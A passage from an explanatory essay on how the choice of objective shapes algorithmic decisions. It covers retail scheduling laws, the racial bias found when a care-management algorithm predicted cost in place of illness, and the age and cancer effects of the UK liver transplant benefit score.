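Some of these rules are constraints, and others are terms in the objective. In the invented shop, cancelling two hours of work on Friday evening saved $30. Under the Los Angeles rules, the shop would owe the worker $15 and still save $15. The payment deters only changes that would save the shop less than the payment itself. When the shop makes a change anyway, the payment covers part of the worker's loss. Legislators set the same rate for everyone, so a student who is glad of a free evening gets the same payment as a mother who has already paid for childcare.

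None of the seven retailers changed their software's algorithm, forecasts or planning period in response to the law. Kwon and Raman therefore attribute the effects they estimate to managers' behaviour. They acknowledge that the minimum wage also rose in July 2023, which makes the law's effect harder to isolate, but an increase a year earlier had not affected schedules. Kwon discloses paid consulting work for some of the retailers' suppliers.

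Schneider, Harknett and a colleague surveyed workers in Seattle and in comparison cities before and after Seattle's scheduling law took effect in 2017. They reported that schedules became more predictable, and that workers slept better and were more financially secure. This is good evidence that such a law can help workers, though it doesn't show what the law costs employers.

Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* describes a randomised study at another retailer in which managers posted schedules at the beginning of the month. Many managers liked the change, but workers in those stores found their schedules no more predictable than workers elsewhere did. They still had only a few days' notice of the month's first shifts. The Los Angeles rule avoids this problem because it requires 14 days' notice before the work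 period starts, so later shifts get more notice.

A law also stays in force when a company loses interest in giving workers advance notice of their shifts. When Gap cut its notice period to ten days, it did not apply the change to stores covered by San Francisco's law.

### Employers' objections

At Gap, changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. This is strong evidence against retailers' common argument that weekly hours have to vary as much as they do because customers are unpredictable. It doesn't weaken the case for short shifts, because a shop can have the same traffic every week and still need twice as many people at lunchtime as at three o'clock.

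A related worry is that fixed schedules prevent managers from putting people where they can sell the most. Kwon's dissertation gives this some support. Kwon argues that flexible scheduling may be a key driver of a store's productivity, but also that inconsistent schedules can make workers late or absent more often. If both are true, a retailer would want some flexibility, but less than a labour-cost target would give it. Williams and colleagues likewise expect there to be a best level of stability, but leave it to others to find. *The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity* (2024) describes the research on predictable and consistent schedules as very limited.

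Some workers, particularly students, want irregular or short hours. Laws that exempt swaps allow for this, and 62% of part-timers in the Gap stores with the swapping app used it to give up or pick up a shift. But it is hard to infer workers' preferences from their availability. About half of Gap's part-timers had a second job, and managers who offered more hours sometimes found that workers couldn't take them. A manager could easily conclude that these workers preferred short hours, when some had taken the other job because Gap gave them too few.

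Farkas (2025), in *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work*, uses records of nearly a million employees to show that unpredictable hours are also widespread at small shops, cafés and restaurants, so the large chains' software is not to blame for all of this. The best remedy may differ even between branches of the same chain. Gallino and Apaolaza (2026), in *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, analysed 280 million shifts at 20 retail chains and found that turnover depended on predictability, managers' flexibility, fairness and local conditions. They recommend using each site's own scheduling records to find out whether people there are leaving because of short rests, uneven notice or refused time off.

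## Selecting patients for extra care: cost in place of need

A retailer that sets a labour-cost target wants lower labour costs, whatever else it wants. In American health care, by contrast, developers have made cost a target because they use it to measure how ill people are.

Many health systems in the United States run *high-risk care management programmes*, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to find the patients who should get a place. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the largest of these tools and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

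### From benefit to need to cost

Ideally, a programme would enrol the patients it helps most. The benefit to one patient is the difference between how she would fare with the programme and without it, and nobody observes both. Health systems therefore use illness as a proxy, assuming that the sickest patients would benefit most. Illness is also hard to express as one number, so the developer used a second proxy, the total cost of the patient's care in the coming year.

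The algorithm took in a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. It used these to predict the patient's total medical spending for the next year. (Specialists call the quantity a program learns to predict its *label*.) The hospital in the study ranked its patients by this prediction and automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for enrolment. If a patient was above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent their primary care doctor some background from the records and asked whether the programme would help.

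Ranking people and taking the top of the list is a simple form of optimisation, even though no solver searches through plans. If a programme has k places, choosing the k people with the highest scores maximises the total score, so whatever the score predicts becomes the objective.

Predicted cost was a reasonable choice. Sicker patients need and receive more care on average, and insurers already record what that care costs. The programme was also partly meant to save money, so it made sense to look for expensive patients. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies used similar algorithms. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

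### Equal scores, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. Some appear in more than one year, so the data cover about 100,000 patient-years. The researchers had the commercial algorithm's inputs, scores and target, which outsiders can seldom inspect, and could link them to medical records.

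At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Test results showed that, at equal scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier clinical research, the difference in blood pressure alone implies a 7.6% difference in death rates, and the difference in blood sugar implies a 30% difference.

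To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They compared the white patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

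The cause was a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Part of that gap reflects which illnesses people had, since it shrinks to $1,144 after controlling for specific illnesses. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Anyone who looked only at average spending would have missed this, because the hospital's Black patients cost 12% more than its white patients, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. But they also had 58% more active chronic conditions.

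The data don't establish why equally ill people cost different amounts. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty keeps some insured patients away from care, because they lack transport or can't leave work or children, and that discrimination and mistrust also play a part. They cite an experiment in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. Some white patients may also have received care they didn't need. In either case, a year's bills measure how much treatment someone got, which is a poor guide to how much they needed.

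### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

The usual test of such an algorithm is *calibration*. An algorithm is calibrated across race when Black and white patients with the same score have the same average outcome. This one passed the test when the outcome was cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black and white patients with the same score differed in average illness at every level of risk that mattered for enrolment.

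Of the four kinds of fault, this was a wrong objective, since the numbers were right and the calculation worked. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs couldn't expose the fault, because neither measures need. A better cost model couldn't have fixed it either. If equally ill Black patients cost less, a model that predicts cost more precisely will rank them lower more reliably. When the researchers trained a new cost model on the hospital's own data, Black patients made up 14.1% of its highest-risk group, compared with 17.7% under the original algorithm.

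Removing race from the inputs could not have helped either, because the algorithm never used it. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), which opposes a general move to take race out of medical risk scores, quotes a handbook by Obermeyer and others. According to the handbook, algorithms "aimed at the wrong target to begin with" are far more common than algorithms that aim at the right target but miss it for some groups.

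Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove, in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, that giving a model more information can make its scores worse when it is trained on a proxy. Suppose two patients each cost $10,000 last year, and one of them lives two hours from the hospital. She was probably the sicker of the two, because people who live that far away tend to get less care for the same illness. Distance will probably also keep her costs below the other patient's next year. A cost model that knows where she lives therefore lowers her score when it should raise it.

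The general rule is to leave out a piece of information if, after accounting for the model's other inputs, it correlates with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. (The simplest version of the proof assumes the prediction is linear in the extra information.) Leaving it out makes the model worse at predicting cost but better at predicting illness. An analyst who checks accuracy only against cost would put the information back.

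Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (a title adapted from Kerr's), argue that bias from a badly measured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. This case suggests why, since the people who built and bought the algorithm had a standard test of quality and the algorithm did well on it.

### Trying other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three algorithms that differed only in their target, using two-thirds of their data, and tested them on the remaining third. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

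| Target of the prediction | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm did best on its own target and reasonably well on the other two. The choice between them nearly doubled the share of Black patients, a difference that someone comparing only general predictive quality might have missed.

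The 46.5% comes from the simulation that swapped patients, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the result of changing the target from cost to illness. As the last column shows, an algorithm trained on illness reached 26.7%. The simulation's figure is probably higher because it used the conditions patients turned out to have, which an algorithm has to predict a year ahead. A hospital that changed its target should expect a result closer to 26.7%.

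The researchers contacted the developer only after finishing their analysis. The developer repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The two teams then kept the same inputs and training process but had the algorithm predict an index combining cost and health instead of future cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

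This is good evidence that the target was the problem, since little else changed, but weaker evidence that patients would benefit. The test measured success by chronic conditions, and the new target presumably included much the same thing, so a large improvement was likely. The test also compared only scores, and no one enrolled patients under the new ones to see whether they got better. In 2019 the developer and the researchers were still planning to build the improved target into a future version. Somebody also has to choose how much weight an index of this kind gives to health relative to money, just as the invented school district had to put a price on a minute of a pupil's time.

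### What the doctors changed

Doctors could also enrol patients whose scores fell below the automatic threshold. They know things about their patients that insurance claims don't contain, so one might expect them to have noticed the sicker patients and corrected the ranking.

They corrected very little of it. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and Obermeyer and colleagues compared these patients with groups of the same size that they selected by other rules.

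| Rule for filling the same number of places | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Sickest (by prediction) among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost, ignoring the original score | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health, ignoring the original score | 29.2% | 7.6% |

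If doctors had picked patients at random at each score level, 18.3% of those enrolled would have been Black. The actual share was 0.9 percentage points higher than that. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have made it 8.6 points higher, so the doctors achieved about a tenth of the increase possible without changing the number of places at each score level. Obermeyer and colleagues report a P value of 0.83 for the difference between actual and random enrolment, so even this small increase may be due to chance.

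The last column is also discouraging, because the patients who joined were no sicker, by this count, than a random draw would have been. That doesn't prove that the doctors chose badly. Some may have passed over a very ill patient because they thought a nurse's help would make no difference, and chosen a healthier one who would use it well. Enrolment also depended on more than the doctors' judgement. Administrative rules excluded some people, such as those in nursing homes, and more than half of the patients above the automatic threshold can't have joined, since the threshold picked out 3% of patients and the programme took 1.3%.

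Like the car-parts merchants with new products, a doctor knows things about individual cases and can tell when a patient is sicker than her score suggests. But any such score is too high for many patients and too low for many others, so one surprising score looks like ordinary error. The fault was a difference between two averages, and a doctor sees too few patients to measure it.

An invented practice gives a sense of the numbers. A doctor has 1,500 patients, 45 of whom (3%) score above the automatic threshold, and eight of the 45 are Black. Suppose that the true gap is one chronic condition and that the number of conditions has a standard deviation of 2.5 within each group. The difference between the averages of eight patients and 37 patients then has a standard error of about 1, as large as the gap itself. In roughly one such practice in seven, the Black patients above the threshold would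 look no sicker than the white ones. In the hospital's full data, the top 3% contains about 3,000 patient-years, of which about 530 belong to Black patients. The standard error falls to around 0.12, and the gap is unmistakable. (The real margin is somewhat wider, because the same patient can appear in several years.)

To notice the bias, even a doctor with many more patients would have had to do a research study, sorting them by score and race and counting their illnesses. She would also have had the least information about the people the algorithm underrated. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9, although they were sicker. Patients whose low spending put them below the 55th percentile never appeared on the doctor's list. Patients themselves were even less able to notice the bias, since someone who isn't invited to join a programme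 may never learn that it exists.

The hospital and the developer had enough data to find the gap, and the developer confirmed it using its own records once the researchers got in touch. To find it, someone had to decide to compare the scores with health as well as with cost.

### Whether a count of illnesses is a better target

A chronic condition counts only if a doctor has recorded it, and people who see doctors less often have fewer conditions on record. *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization* acknowledges this limitation in its comparison of Black and white patients in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Black patients used fewer services, so they had fewer recorded conditions than white patients who were equally ill.

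*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows that a model using age, race and body mass index to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes underestimated the risk of having the disease in every group. The error was especially large for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

This criticism strengthens the finding about cost but weakens the proposed remedy. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap at equal scores is larger than 26.3%. The blood pressure and laboratory results also support the finding, because they don't depend on a diagnosis, though they do depend on the patient turning up for the test. But an algorithm that predicts recorded conditions would still rank under-diagnosed people too low. It would reduce the bias without eliminating it, and an audit that measured health by the same count of recorded conditions wouldn't detect the bias that remained.

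A simpler flaw in the count is that it treats all conditions alike. An underactive thyroid and heart failure each add one. A health system could weight conditions by severity or predict test results instead, but either choice would also leave things out. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that there is no single, precise way to measure health, but they argue that the choice of target deserves far more work than developers usually give it.

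### Whether cost is right for a programme that should save money

A health system might reply that it never meant to find the sickest patients. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost as a proxy for need from those who want to identify expensive patients in order to reduce spending. For the second group, cost seems to be the actual objective.

Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that care management programmes prevent sudden deteriorations that lead to emergency treatment, but increase spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost therefore includes much spending that a programme can't reduce or will raise. The patients selected by the algorithm trained on total cost accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.2% for the algorithm trained on chronic conditions. So a hospital interested in savings would have given up very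 little of the avoidable cost by switching to chronic conditions. Predicting avoidable cost directly would have done better than either, and would have raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% under the total-cost algorithm to 21.0%.

None of the three targets measures benefit, though. One patient may need emergency care whatever a nurse does, while another with fewer conditions may need only a little help to stay out of hospital. To estimate benefit, a health system could offer places at random among patients with similar scores, then compare those who received an offer with those who didn't. If there are too few places for everyone, some of these patients would miss out even without a lottery.

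### Since 2019

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 article, cautions that the findings come from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. The developer's national replication partly addresses that concern, as does *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019), which used a nationally representative American survey. It found that models trained to predict high spending inherited a similar racial bias, and that simple statistical corrections reduced it considerably.

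*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), a newer audit, also supports this explanation. It compares two models of the same type with the same inputs, one trained on cost and the other on the number of conditions. Training on conditions substantially reduced the gap, and the audit put the difference between the two models at 0.47 conditions, in a group that averaged 1.35. It also looked for subgroups in which the model trained on conditions made errors and flagged none. But its measure of health was again the number of recorded conditions, so it can't resolve the concern about missed diagnoses.

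Algorithms are still common in this kind of work. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* collects views from health organisations. One of them, an insurer or other payer, says it uses algorithms in almost every part of its business, including care and case management. A professional body in the same study calls for basic information about which clinical algorithms are in use and whether they take race into account.

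*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the algorithm in the original case broke no regulator's rule, complied with privacy law, used no racial attribute and predicted cost accurately for every group. A rule against using race as an input would not have caught the fault, and neither would a rule requiring accurate predictions. To catch it, a regulator would have to require developers or hospitals to compare scores, separately for each group, with an outcome other than the one the algorithm predicts. Developers and hospitals can do that only if they keep records of race, even when the algorithm doesn't use them.

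*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* puts more weight on training. It suggests that data scientists may not have realised how much unequal access to care would affect a prediction of cost, that compliance teams may not have known how to audit for it, and that clinicians may not have known that years of undertreatment could lower a patient's score. Training might well help the first two groups, who can change the target or run the comparison. A doctor who knows about the problem has reason to recheck a low score, but she still can't tell from one patient how large the error is.

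The National Health Service divides money between areas using formulas that aim at equal access for equal need. *Estimating the burden of underdiagnosis within England* warns that such formulas often estimate need from diagnosed conditions. Many conditions are never diagnosed: *Unveiling the hidden burden*, a 2025 study of England, cites estimates that about 30% of high blood pressure and diabetes cases and 36% of depression cases go undetected. Areas where people struggle to get a diagnosis may therefore receive too little money, and so have less to spend on finding the missed cases.

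## Ranking patients for liver transplants in the United Kingdom

The American care programmes ranked patients by predicted cost, a poor measure of illness. Britain's scheme for allocating donated livers predicts how long people will live, which is much closer to what patients and surgeons want. Its most disputed feature is the number of years of survival it counts, a less visible choice than what to predict.

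NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that allocates organs, launched the National Liver Offering Scheme on 20 March 2018. Before then, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, NHSBT offered each liver to a transplant centre based on the donor's location, and the centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. The new scheme puts adults from all seven centres on one national list. It aims to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

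### How the score works

According to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a donated liver is offered first to people who will die very soon without a transplant, then to a few other special groups. If none of them takes it, a computer ranks adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer by their *Transplant Benefit Score*, and NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) offers the liver to the person at the top. If that person or their doctors decline, the next person gets the offer.

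The score comes from two statistical models. One predicts the patient's survival on the waiting list without a transplant, and the other predicts her survival with this particular liver. Together they use 28 characteristics of the donor and the patient. If S_W(t) is her predicted chance of being alive at time t without the transplant and S_T(t) her chance with it, the score is

benefit = ∫₀⁵ [S_T(t) − S_W(t)] dt

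The area under a survival curve is the expected time lived, so the score is the number of extra days the transplant is expected to give a patient within the next five years. It can't exceed 1,826 days, however long she might live.

Each model starts from a baseline curve, the survival curve of a reference patient, and adjusts it for each patient's risk. If the reference patient has an 80% chance of surviving a year, someone with twice the risk of dying at any given time has a 64% chance (0.8 squared).

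The score decides only some liver transplants. It covers livers from donors who die through loss of brain function, but when a donor dies because the heart has stopped, centres still choose the recipient. A random draw also sends about one in ten of the livers that reach the elective list to patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports 6,623 transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years. About 2,400 livers went to patients through the named ranking for chronic disease and cancer, not counting a few months of 2020 when the pandemic interrupted it.

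### What the five-year limit leaves out

Suppose two patients, aged 30 and 65, are waiting for the same liver. The 30-year-old would live another 5 years on average without a transplant and 35 with one. The 65-year-old would live another 1 year on average without a transplant and 12 with one. If we assume for simplicity that each patient's risk of death is constant over time, someone with an average of m years left can expect to live m(1 − e^(−T/m)) of the next T years.

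| Years counted | Benefit to the 30-year-old | Benefit to the 65-year-old | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 − 3.2 = 1.5 years | 4.1 − 1.0 = 3.1 years | the 65-year-old |
| 10 | 8.7 − 4.3 = 4.4 years | 6.8 − 1.0 = 5.8 years | the 65-year-old |
| 20 | 15.2 − 4.9 = 10.3 years | 9.7 − 1.0 = 8.7 years | the 30-year-old |
| No limit | 35 − 5 = 30 years | 12 − 1 = 11 years | the 30-year-old |

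The older patient's benefit is twice the younger's over a five-year horizon, but little more than a third of it over a lifetime. The older patient still ranks first with a ten-year horizon, and the order reverses only between 15 and 16 years.

The five-year horizon is part of the objective because it counts each day in the first five years equally and ignores later days, but it doesn't appear in a list of the score's inputs. When the scheme began, PSC Support, a charity for people with the bile-duct disease primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), told patients that the score took account of features such as age, time on the list and blood tests. A patient could tell from this that her age mattered, but not whether it raised or lowered her score.

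The five-year limit also makes the scheme's two aims seem to conflict less than they do. Giving the liver to the 65-year-old is more likely to prevent a death on the list, but giving it to the 30-year-old adds more years of life. Most of those extra years come after the first five, so the scheme doesn't count them.

*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that, as a further consequence, the ranking depends mostly on need. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with one is around 4.5 years for most groups. The score subtracts predicted survival on the waiting list from that number, so it varies mostly with the waiting-list prediction, although predicting survival after the operation was the main reason for replacing the old formula.

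### The evidence on age

In 2024, Attia and colleagues modelled the effect of age using records of patients the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002, combined with synthetic data. Of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough for the waiting list. The researchers compared patients aged 25–49 with those aged 60 or over. The two groups were equally ill by three standard measures, including the British one, UKELD, on which both had a median of 56.

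| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant (within five years) | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 days | 1,317 days |

Older patients could reach a score that made an offer likely even with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes this finding.

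The short horizon explains why the two predictions for survival with a transplant are almost identical, but not the gap of about 600 days in predicted survival without one, which accounts for nearly all the difference in scores. That gap may be real, if older people die sooner at the same measured severity. But Attia and colleagues caution that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions inaccurate. For instance, patients leave those data when they receive a transplant, so a model has to estimate how long they would have lived without it. If the estimate for younger people is too high, the score has a parameter fault as well as a short horizon, and counting more years wouldn't correct that fault.

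Evidence from a different group of patients suggests that the age gap shrinks when researchers count more years. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who had a transplant with people who didn't, and estimates a gain of 4.9 years at ages 18–29, 6.4 at 30–49, 6.3 at 50–69 and 3.7 from 70. People in their thirties and forties gained about as much as those in their fifties and sixties, rather than half as much, though the youngest adults gained less. These estimates are rough because doctors don't choose transplant recipients at random.

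Waiting times changed in the direction the modelling implies. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger people were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Younger patients also waited longer under the old system, but the gap was much smaller. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*, which relays the BBC's figures, puts it at around 40 days before 2018 for people aged 26–39.

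### Patients with liver cancer

In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. NHSBT's statisticians had built separate models for people with and without cancer, using different data. In a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), Attia, Rowe and colleagues described the result. If two patients were otherwise identical, the score predicted that the one with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list, which lowered the estimated benefit of giving her a transplant.

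Each model could look sensible on its own, and Narayanan and colleagues explain that the fault became visible only when someone ran the same patient through both. They suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. A reader's comment on their essay cites a reply, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to the reader's summary, young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers, and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could justify a lower priority for some of them, but it doesn't explain why a tumour should lengthen anyone's predicted survival without treatment.

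NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) updated the score's estimates and baseline curves on 4 October 2022. According to its account of the methods, its statisticians had compared 14 simulated versions of the allocation with what happened to real candidates in 2018–19. The baseline curves still didn't match doctors' experience, and there was little reliable waiting-list data beyond two years, so the statisticians tried artificial curves. For patients without cancer, they took a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease and applied a published short-term death rate to every day of the next five years, according to NHSBT. This assumes that his daily risk of death in year five is the same as the risk doctors observed over a much shorter period.

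The revision responded to the low number of offers to cancer patients and came five months before the letter in *The Lancet*. In April 2025 the seven patient groups were still asking whether it had worked.

### Deaths before and after 2018

Before the launch, researchers used simulations to compare rules for allocating livers. Ranking by *need* favours the patient who would die soonest without a transplant. Ranking by *utility* favours the patient who would live longest with one, and ranking by *benefit* favours the patient whose life a transplant would extend most. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that a benefit rule reduced deaths on the list and produced the most years of life. It also explains that British policy judges a scheme by survival from the day a patient joins the list. Measuring survival from the day of the operation would leave out everyone who died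 waiting.

The official figures since then are less clear. Among adults who joined the elective list before the scheme, 10–11% died within a year or left the list because their condition had worsened. Since the launch, that share has ranged from 6% in the best year to 12% in the worst. The share within two years of joining was 12–14% before the scheme and 9–14% after it. The later figures include the pandemic, when several centres temporarily closed.

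Attia and colleagues criticise the score but report that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and that death rates became equal across age groups. NHSBT also found no significant change in survival 90 days or one year after a transplant, so giving more livers to older patients has not visibly worsened early results. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from calculating benefit. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that it came from the score predicting need better than its predecessor, or from the national list helping very ill patients in areas where they had previously been less likely to get a liver.

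### The case for the scheme

NHSBT told the BBC that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives. With about 700 people on the list and too few livers, some patients have to wait under any ranking. One reader of Narayanan and colleagues' essay objected that the old rule was also a statistical formula, and that they seemed to dislike the new one only because it had more variables. The old arrangement was also unfair, because a patient's chances depended partly on which centre's list she was on and where donors died.

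The developers chose a five-year horizon because their data went no further. The patient groups reply that more data now exist, which is true for survival after a transplant, where the records get longer every year. Records of survival without a transplant don't improve in the same way, because most people on the list get a liver, die or leave within a few years. A longer horizon would therefore rely even more on artificial survival curves.

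There is also a good argument for helping the older patient first that doesn't depend on the horizon. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant ever, but someone who misses today's liver may get another. Suppose a second liver that suits either invented patient arrives a year later. The 30-year-old has an 82% chance of surviving until then, and the 65-year-old 37%. Treating the older patient first gives the two of them 41.6 more years of life in total, on average, compared with 40.0 if the younger goes first. If the second liver takes two years to arrive, the totals are 37.1 and 37.5, and the younger patient should go first. (The sums ignore anyone else who could use the second liver.)

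Putting urgent patients first is therefore reasonable as long as younger patients also get transplants soon. One patient who had a transplant at 39 told the charities they had waited more than three years and were too ill to work by the second year. Others described having suicidal thoughts while on the list. The score measures only survival, so this suffering doesn't affect a patient's ranking unless it also predicts death.

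### How long the warnings took

A patient group described the age problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In comments quoted by Narayanan and colleagues, it told the scheme's planners that stopping the calculation at five years would underestimate the gain to younger people, and that a long wait would damage their careers and family lives. The group identified the fault by reasoning, without a figure for how many days a younger patient would lose. NHSBT kept the five-year limit at the launch and in the 2022 revision. Narayanan and colleagues found no clear reason for keeping it, and suggest that the developers may not have realised how large the effect was.

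| Problem | Starting point | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested software change to the list of named patients | Introduced 11 September 2019 | NHSBT removed it on 19 September 2019 | 8 days |
| Weight given to being in hospital | Score updated 4 October 2022 | NHSBT set the weight to zero on 23 May 2023 | 7½ months |
| Few offers to cancer patients | Launch, March 2018 | NHSBT updated the models in October 2022 | 4½ years |
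| Younger patients' benefit understated | Patient group's warning, 2015 | Draft review recommended changing the use of age, September 2025 | About 10 years, with the change still to come |

Official monitoring worked best when NHSBT could correct a fault by reversing a change or altering one number. A committee of liver doctors followed the results, and the weight for hospital patients changed after the committee discussed it. By contrast, the cancer problem needed new models, and the age problem raised the question of what the scheme was for. Monitoring draws on the whole national registry and its results go to people who can change the score, advantages that no individual patient or doctor has.

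The monitoring data contained a sign of the age effect. The median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56, but the age mix of people receiving the livers covered by the scheme changed significantly between periods. A statistician can report such a change without deciding whether it is a fault, and more transplants for older people may look like success if the aim is to prevent deaths on the list.

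Patients had great difficulty seeing the problem themselves. In November 2023 the Financial Times published an investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. According to Narayanan and colleagues, she learned by accident that the score existed, and her liver doctors knew little about it and couldn't override it. She couldn't appeal, and when she asked the health service for an explanation, she was told repeatedly that she wouldn't understand.

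She eventually found an online calculator made by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, and saw how the score treated younger people. Harrison also worked on both of Attia's studies. The calculator lets a patient change only her age and see how her score changes, which she can't learn by waiting for a phone call. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. Attia's modelling suggests he exaggerated, since some younger patients in very urgent need could reach that score, but it supports his general complaint.

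Even after doctors agreed on a change, it could take years to put into effect. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* makes the Liver Advisory Group responsible for recommending changes to allocation. The group must meet at least twice a year, each transplant centre has one vote, and the listed members include no patients. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to the draft review, the review said that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier were still not in place. The charity called for better computer systems and enough staff and money to make changes promptly.

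In the meantime, centres could give the livers they allocated themselves to patients whom the score disadvantaged. PSC Support describes this as a lifeline for some patients. This in effect let centres override the score, but only when they received a suitable liver.

### The 2025 review and a move towards need

In March 2025 the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) asked patients for their views to support an NHSBT review of the whole scheme. The seven patient groups responded in April, asking for peer review of the algorithm, a reassessment of the weight given to age, and some consideration of quality of life. NHSBT presented draft recommendations to patients in September.

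According to PSC Support, the draft would replace the benefit calculation with a score based on need. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable. The score would include clinical factors beyond UKELD, might include quality of life, and would give standard extra points for certain diagnoses. Patients would also get an appeals process and a tool for calculating their own priority.

Ranking patients by need without considering age addresses the complaint about age differently from extending the time horizon. In the invented pair, a need-based score still puts the 65-year-old first because she is likely to die sooner, and it ignores the decades the 30-year-old could gain. For the patients in Attia's study, who were equally ill by the standard measures, it could remove much of the older group's advantage. But if older people do die sooner at the same severity, ignoring age will leave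 more of them to die waiting. Narayanan and colleagues would rather collect better data or set limits on the age distribution of recipients, though they accept that removing age may be easier to defend to the public.

Quality of life is harder to include. PSC Support agrees with the review that doctors lack validated tools for measuring it in this setting. Narayanan and colleagues warn that adjusting years of life for quality can disadvantage disabled people, because a transplant may save a person's life without removing her disability. Giving patients extra points for severe symptoms while they wait would avoid some of this problem, since the points would depend on how much a patient is suffering now, not on how healthy she will be after the transplant.

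NHSBT has already given special priority, outside the score, to patients with a sudden, severe worsening of chronic liver disease. Many are in their thirties or forties. They used to be considered too sick for a transplant, and 70% died within 28 days, according to the Royal Free Hospital. NHSBT changed the allocation rules after work by the Liver Advisory Group and the seven centres. Registrations of these patients rose from three or fewer a year before 2021 to between 15 and 25 in each of the next four full years.

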